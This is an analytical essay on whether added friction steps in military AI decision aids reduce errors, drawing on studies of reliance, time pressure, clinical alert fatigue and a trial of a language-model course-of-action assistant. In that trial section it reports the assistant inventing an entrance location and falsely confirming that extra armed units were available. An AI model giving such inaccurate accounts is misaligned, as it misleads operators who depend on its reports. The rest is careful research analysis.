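In these experiments, the cadets seem to have rejected many useful corrections, the Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on a machine's recommendation than on a person's, and the Australian trainees made little use of accurate labels. Much of the concern about military aids is that users will accept too much of their advice, but a design that lowers acceptance of all advice could make users like these perform worse.

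Suppose cadets make 1,000 aircraft identifications with the habits reconstructed above. Their first answers are right 77% of the time, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The advice would correct a wrong first answer in 184 cases and contradict a right one in 154. If the cadets accept half of the corrections and 10% of the wrong advice, they end with about 847 right answers, compared with 770 if they worked alone and 800 if they always followed the aid.

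Suppose that a stern warning halves both kinds of switching. It prevents about 8 harmful changes but also about 46 useful ones, so right answers fall to about 808. Anyone who counted only overreliance would think the warning had worked. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about six times as much harm as ignoring right advice.

That condition could hold for some decisions to open fire, where a false identification may kill a civilian and a missed one may only delay an attack. But rejecting good advice can also kill civilians. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

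People are not cautious in every military task, however. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted AI advice too much in a simulated task where they had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians. It made no difference whether the advice came from a robot in the room or one on a screen. Because officers may trust advice too much or too little, a headquarters could measure how often they accept right and wrong advice with the present interface before it adds warnings or delays. If they already reject many useful corrections, showing source data beside each claim is a better first choice than another general warning, because it gives them a reason to accept good advice as well as a way to find errors.

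### From short labels to drafted prose

None of these experiments tested fluent prose from a language model. Defense One describes the cadets as resisting a mistaken chatbot, but the advice they received was a short statement that an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The Australian labels named objects. Advice this short contains no fluent argument that could make a wrong answer convincing, and the cadets could compare it with the picture of the aircraft in front of them. An officer reading a well-written paragraph about an enemy reserve has no picture to compare it with, so cadets who reject a wrong aircraft label might still accept a wrong written estimate.

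In a Brazilian project, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline aid for air force image analysts. It searches military manuals for relevant passages, passes them to a language model and cites the sources in its answers. In a pilot study, four analysts took a ten-question test on their own doctrine, using only the manual, and the aid took the same test separately. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the aid took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average.

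The analysts did not use the aid's answers, so the pilot measured neither overreliance nor underreliance. They also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7, so an analyst might welcome a machine draft. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare this manual work with work in which analysts have the aid, using measures that include questionnaires on workload, usability and trust.

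That comparison could also test several interface features if the researchers included some answers they knew to be wrong. The aid can already give an answer alone or with a justification of two to four lines, and it can show the passage from the manual. Giving analysts the same wrong answer in each form would show whether the justification makes them more likely to accept it and whether the passage helps them catch the error. With only four analysts the result would be very uncertain, and Dantas and colleagues note that few people have the training for this work, so each analyst would have to judge many answers in every form. Enough of those answers would have to be right to show how often each form leads analysts to reject good advice.

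## Whether added steps survive the pace of a command post

The Brazilian aid finished its doctrine test in about a quarter of the time the analysts took, and such speed is a large part of why commands buy these tools. A step that makes an officer stop and think uses up some of the time saved. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that earlier comparisons of these designs put no explicit time pressure on participants. A design that worked under those conditions may fail when a headquarters has only ten minutes.

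### What commands want from the tools

In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly*, four serving US officers argue for speed (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026). They expect a planner who works interactively with a model to cut planning from days to hours, and they quote Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander: "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die." They do not report measurements of the time saved in a real headquarters, and they explicitly leave aside how far officers should trust the tools.

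The 2026 war with Iran shows how fast such tools may have to work. According to Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and there were strong indications that they used AI in targeting. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although individual decisions could take longer because many people work in parallel and staffs prepare some targets long in advance. Even so, adding a three-minute step for each target would have taken 50 hours of staff time.

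A US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people. Marijan writes that later reporting blamed outdated intelligence, not AI. If so, a check on the age or source of the information would have had the best chance of catching the mistake, but such checks are easy to drop when the list is long.

### A trial with a course-of-action assistant

CAE, which makes military simulators, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested a language-model assistant in a task with a running clock. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten CAE employees with no military experience had to protect a sensitive site on a computer map. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle against threats such as intruders and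 false alarms.

The assistant used three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, another turned that plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds of each new event, and the third answered typed questions. Each participant completed four sessions, with and without the assistant, at low demand (five threats, one after another) and high demand (fourteen, some at the same time). An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

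| Measure | Low demand, alone | Low demand, assistant | High demand, alone | High demand, assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds until investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Workload score | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability score | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Trust score | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

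The assistant had no measurable benefit. At high demand, participants investigated about two fewer threats out of fourteen when they had it, a significant difference. They spent roughly a fifth of their time looking at its text, and their time watching the map fell from 386 to 312 seconds. Yet they seldom used it actively and asked it roughly one real question per session.

Price and colleagues judged from the logs that most of the advice was credible, but they did not measure its accuracy. Some of it was false. The assistant invented a location for the main entrance, and when a participant asked for more armed units, it confirmed that they were available, although there was only one unit. The trial measured distraction but not overreliance, because it did not count how often people followed such errors.

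The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the assistant worsened workload, usability and trust, especially at high demand. Participants felt more rushed with the assistant, but its effects on overall workload and usability were not significant. The busier scenario clearly affected both. Trust in the assistant also fell when demand rose, but this measure had no session without the assistant for comparison.

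A trial with ten participants can detect only large effects. The published test result implies that the true drop in threats investigated at high demand could be from about 8 to 25 percentage points. For threats resolved, the margin of error could be as wide as 14 points either way, so the assistant might have noticeably helped or harmed performance without the trial detecting it. The participants were also learning to use the simulation and the assistant at the same time, and the task may have been too simple to need advice. An experienced watch officer might have ignored the text or made better use of it.

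The assistant had no forcing step, so the trial is only indirect evidence about friction. But a second draft, a source panel or a box for a first judgment would also make the officer look away from the map, and in a busy command post that may matter more than the time the step takes.

### Do hurried people accept more errors?

Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 people in the United States 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many fictional aliens as possible. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and some medicines were correct but not the best choice. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the participants saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

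The table counts overreliance as accepting a wrong or second-best recommendation. The accuracy score gives half credit for a second-best answer.

| Design | Timers | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice first | No | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Advice first | Yes | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Judgment first | No | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Judgment first | Yes | 44% | 55 | 76% |
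| No advice | No | – | 86 | 66% |
| No advice | Yes | – | 44 | 51% |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the advice was shown first. Under time pressure, the judgment-first design led to significantly less overreliance than the advice-first design. It was also significantly slower, and the two designs did not differ significantly in accuracy.

At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, earn about 22 points and accept about seven faulty recommendations. A person who makes a judgment first, at 55 seconds per puzzle, would finish about 22, earn about 17 points and accept about four faulty recommendations. Advice-first is therefore better if an unanswered question does as much harm as a wrong answer, and judgment-first is better if wrong answers do much more harm. A late reply to a routine request for information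 may be an example of the first case, and an error in the boundary between two units may be an example of the second.

In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of designs, those who often accepted faulty advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they recorded their own judgment before seeing the advice, and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others gained nothing from the extra step, so a staff could reserve it for hard questions and for officers who tend to accept advice too readily. The staff would need a record of past decisions to identify those officers.

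In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timers on and off and found no significant rise in overreliance. People who had worked with a timer stayed quick after it was removed. Officers who learn to use an aid in a fast exercise might likewise keep skipping checks when they have time for them.

Time pressure also affects experts, though the evidence on them is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct first estimate. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger.

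*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same sessions, reports that average reliance on the advice was modestly higher with a time limit (0.55) than without one (0.49), where 1 means complete adoption. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier results. Time pressure raised reliance on automation in one study and lowered it in another.

Differences in which part of the task is rushed may explain some of the conflict. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which everyone answered before seeing the advice. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect, but less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the advice less. A staff that makes officers record a judgment and then rushes their comparison with the advice could therefore lose good corrections. Answering before seeing the advice does not always take longer.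 Fogliato (2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the time spent did not differ.

### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment closest to staff work. Participants, 393 US adults, received seven documents about a polluted town and wrote an essay explaining whether the council should accept the polluter's settlement offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, errors and repetition.

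| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With thirty minutes, the order reversed, though no two groups differed significantly. The overall change in pattern between the two time limits was significant. People who started alone used the extra time to find their own arguments, while those who started with the chatbot added hardly any beyond what it had given them.

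Starting alone had two other advantages in the longer session. Participants who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it. Participants who had it throughout remembered the main points of about two documents, compared with three for those who never had it. That difference in recall would matter to an officer who must answer the commander's questions about an estimate.

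The experiment does not show whether late access to the chatbot protects people from wrong advice, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. It does show a drawback of judgment-first that studies of single answers miss. An officer who has ten minutes for a whole estimate and works alone for nearly seven of them may finish with a worse product. A staff could shorten the first judgment, perhaps to one line, but the experiment did not test that.

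### Alerts that doctors override

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when a step appears every day for years, but hospitals have that evidence. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor must respond before continuing. Alert fatigue means responding less as the same kind of alert keeps appearing.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study of two university hospitals where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts (93%). At two other large medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 6,551 overrides among 7,098 alerts (92%) at a Saudi hospital in 2020.

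Requiring a written comment does not stop people from overriding warnings. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined the most serious alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, which required a comment. Staff overrode 11,350 of them in four months, about 93 a day. The study included only overridden alerts, so it does not show what share of alerts staff overrode.

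An override is not necessarily a mistake. In the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the reasons doctors gave most often were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have meant to do so, and others may have picked the reason that was quickest to enter. Many alerts are also irrelevant to the patient. The override rate for allergy alerts was already 83% at the start of the nine-year period, so fatigue that built up during those years can explain only a small part of the final rate.

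*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit that carries over to the alerts that matter. The same paper cites reductions of up to 81% in medication errors in hospitals with such alert systems, so alerts can be worth having even when doctors override most of them. A headquarters should therefore judge an added step by whether officers stop for the drafts that are wrong, not by how often they click past it.

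Like staff officers, doctors work under pressure with lives at stake. But doctors who get a drug alert have to recheck their own prescriptions, whereas officers would be checking a machine's draft. Officers might resent this less, or they might think the machine's work needs less checking than their own.

### How a step disappears

If officers complain about an added step during an exercise, such as the first-judgment box, an administrator might switch it off for the night and nobody might restore it. The software can easily prevent this by recording each change of setting and restoring the step after a fixed period unless the commander decides otherwise. But removing a step shouldn't be too hard, because useless steps ought to be removed.

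When officers click through an added step, it stays in the procedure but no longer makes them think. The software can record how long each entry took and how often the officer changed anything afterwards. A median of four seconds on a field where officers must give a reason suggests that they aren't thinking about it. However, once officers know that someone checks these times, they can leave the window open to lengthen them without giving the entry more thought.

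A busy section chief may also hand the form to a junior officer, who fills it in for every draft. The junior officer may do this carefully and catch some errors, but the decision-maker has not formed a judgment first. If the junior officer asks another model to write the entry, nobody has formed one. Text logs will not reliably show either case. To check, a commander can ask the decision-maker, away from the screen, what would have changed the choice.

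The hardest workaround to detect is the use of a different tool. An officer who finds the approved interface slow can draft a paragraph elsewhere and paste it into the order. Every draft left in the official system would still have a complete entry, so compliance would look perfect even though the hurried work was missing from the record. Comparing the number of orders and estimates the headquarters issued with the number in the system would reveal a gap, but not how the missing documents were drafted. Users tend to rate forcing designs as more complex, so some will probably move to easier tools even without a crisis.

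### Where to keep the friction

Suppose that a staff uses an aid to produce 40 products a day, and an added step takes three minutes per product. Applying the step to all of them takes two hours a day. If only five of the products affect a decision, applying it to just those takes 15 minutes.

Limiting the step to five products a day instead of 40 saves time overall, but the time spent per error stopped stays the same. Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong and the step cuts the share of wrong drafts that staff accept from 50% to 40%. Among 40 products, eight are wrong and the step stops 0.8 errors a day, which takes 150 minutes per error stopped. Among five products, one is wrong and the step stops 0.1 errors a day, again taking 150 minutes per error. Selective friction is worthwhile only if errors in those five products are more harmful or more common than errors in the rest. It also leaves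 the other seven wrong drafts a day without the step.

High stakes and irreversibility are sensible grounds for choosing the five. However, someone has to apply the label, and an officer in a hurry has a reason to call a product routine. Routine products can also contain dangerous errors. A wrong start time in a movement table, which nobody would describe as a decision, could put two convoys on the same bridge at once.

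A staff could instead keep friction in planning and remove it in execution. The essay experiment partly supports this, since starting alone went with better work only when people had half an hour. But the tools may shrink planning from days to hours, and plans change after an operation starts. A boundary that a staff draws in contact with the enemy is as dangerous as one it drew the week before, but gets less checking.

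Using low confidence as the trigger would leave most drafts alone but miss most of the errors. If each of the 40 products were a single answer, hedged at the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, a hedge would trigger the step on five or six of them and catch only two of the eight errors, because the other six would be stated confidently.

A commander can also make the step mandatory by order, for example "no change to a unit boundary leaves this headquarters until the operations officer has compared it with the division order". This protects the check from administrators and impatient colleagues, and names the person responsible. The order cannot make that person think, as the hospital comment boxes show, and it may delay an urgent change while the operations officer is asleep or on another call. It should therefore name a deputy and allow an exception for emergencies, and the staff should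 count how often they use the exception.

### When delay is worse than the error

A command post may have good reason to accept some wrong drafts to avoid delay, since a unit under fire may be better off with a roughly right order now than a correct one in ten minutes. Extra steps also use up attention, which was scarce in the site-protection trial. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that requiring human control can add mental load under stress and so cause accidents. Pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they do.

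The comparison is limited because the launch is a narrow task that engineers can test many times, and the pilot still monitors it. A language model drafts each order for a new situation, and its mistakes may not show until troops move. But Kahn's example does show that a human step, like the aid, needs evidence in its favour.

With delay added to the break-even rule, a step is worth keeping over a given period if

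E × harm of a wrong draft > R × harm of rejecting a right draft + M × harm per minute of delay

where E is the number of wrong drafts it stops, R is the number of right drafts it makes officers reject, and M is the delay in minutes. M is often smaller than the time the step takes. If the operations officer spends three minutes on a boundary while the fires section is still finishing its part of the order, the order leaves no later. If everyone is waiting for the boundary, all three minutes count.

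An exercise could measure E, R and M by giving staffs the same drafts with and without the step, at slow and fast tempo, and recording when subordinate units receive a usable order. It would have to run long enough for the step to become routine. The harm per minute is harder to estimate. A simulation could approximate it by issuing the same order at different times and comparing casualties or missed objectives, though the estimate would depend on the scenario.

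By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 385 wrong drafts with each interface to detect a fall in their acceptance from 50% to 40%, even if every decision is independent. A headquarters that met eight wrong drafts a day would need about seven weeks per interface. If it used the added step only on the five deciding products, and met one wrong draft a day among them, it would need more than a year per interface. The exercise planners would therefore have to plant most of the errors.
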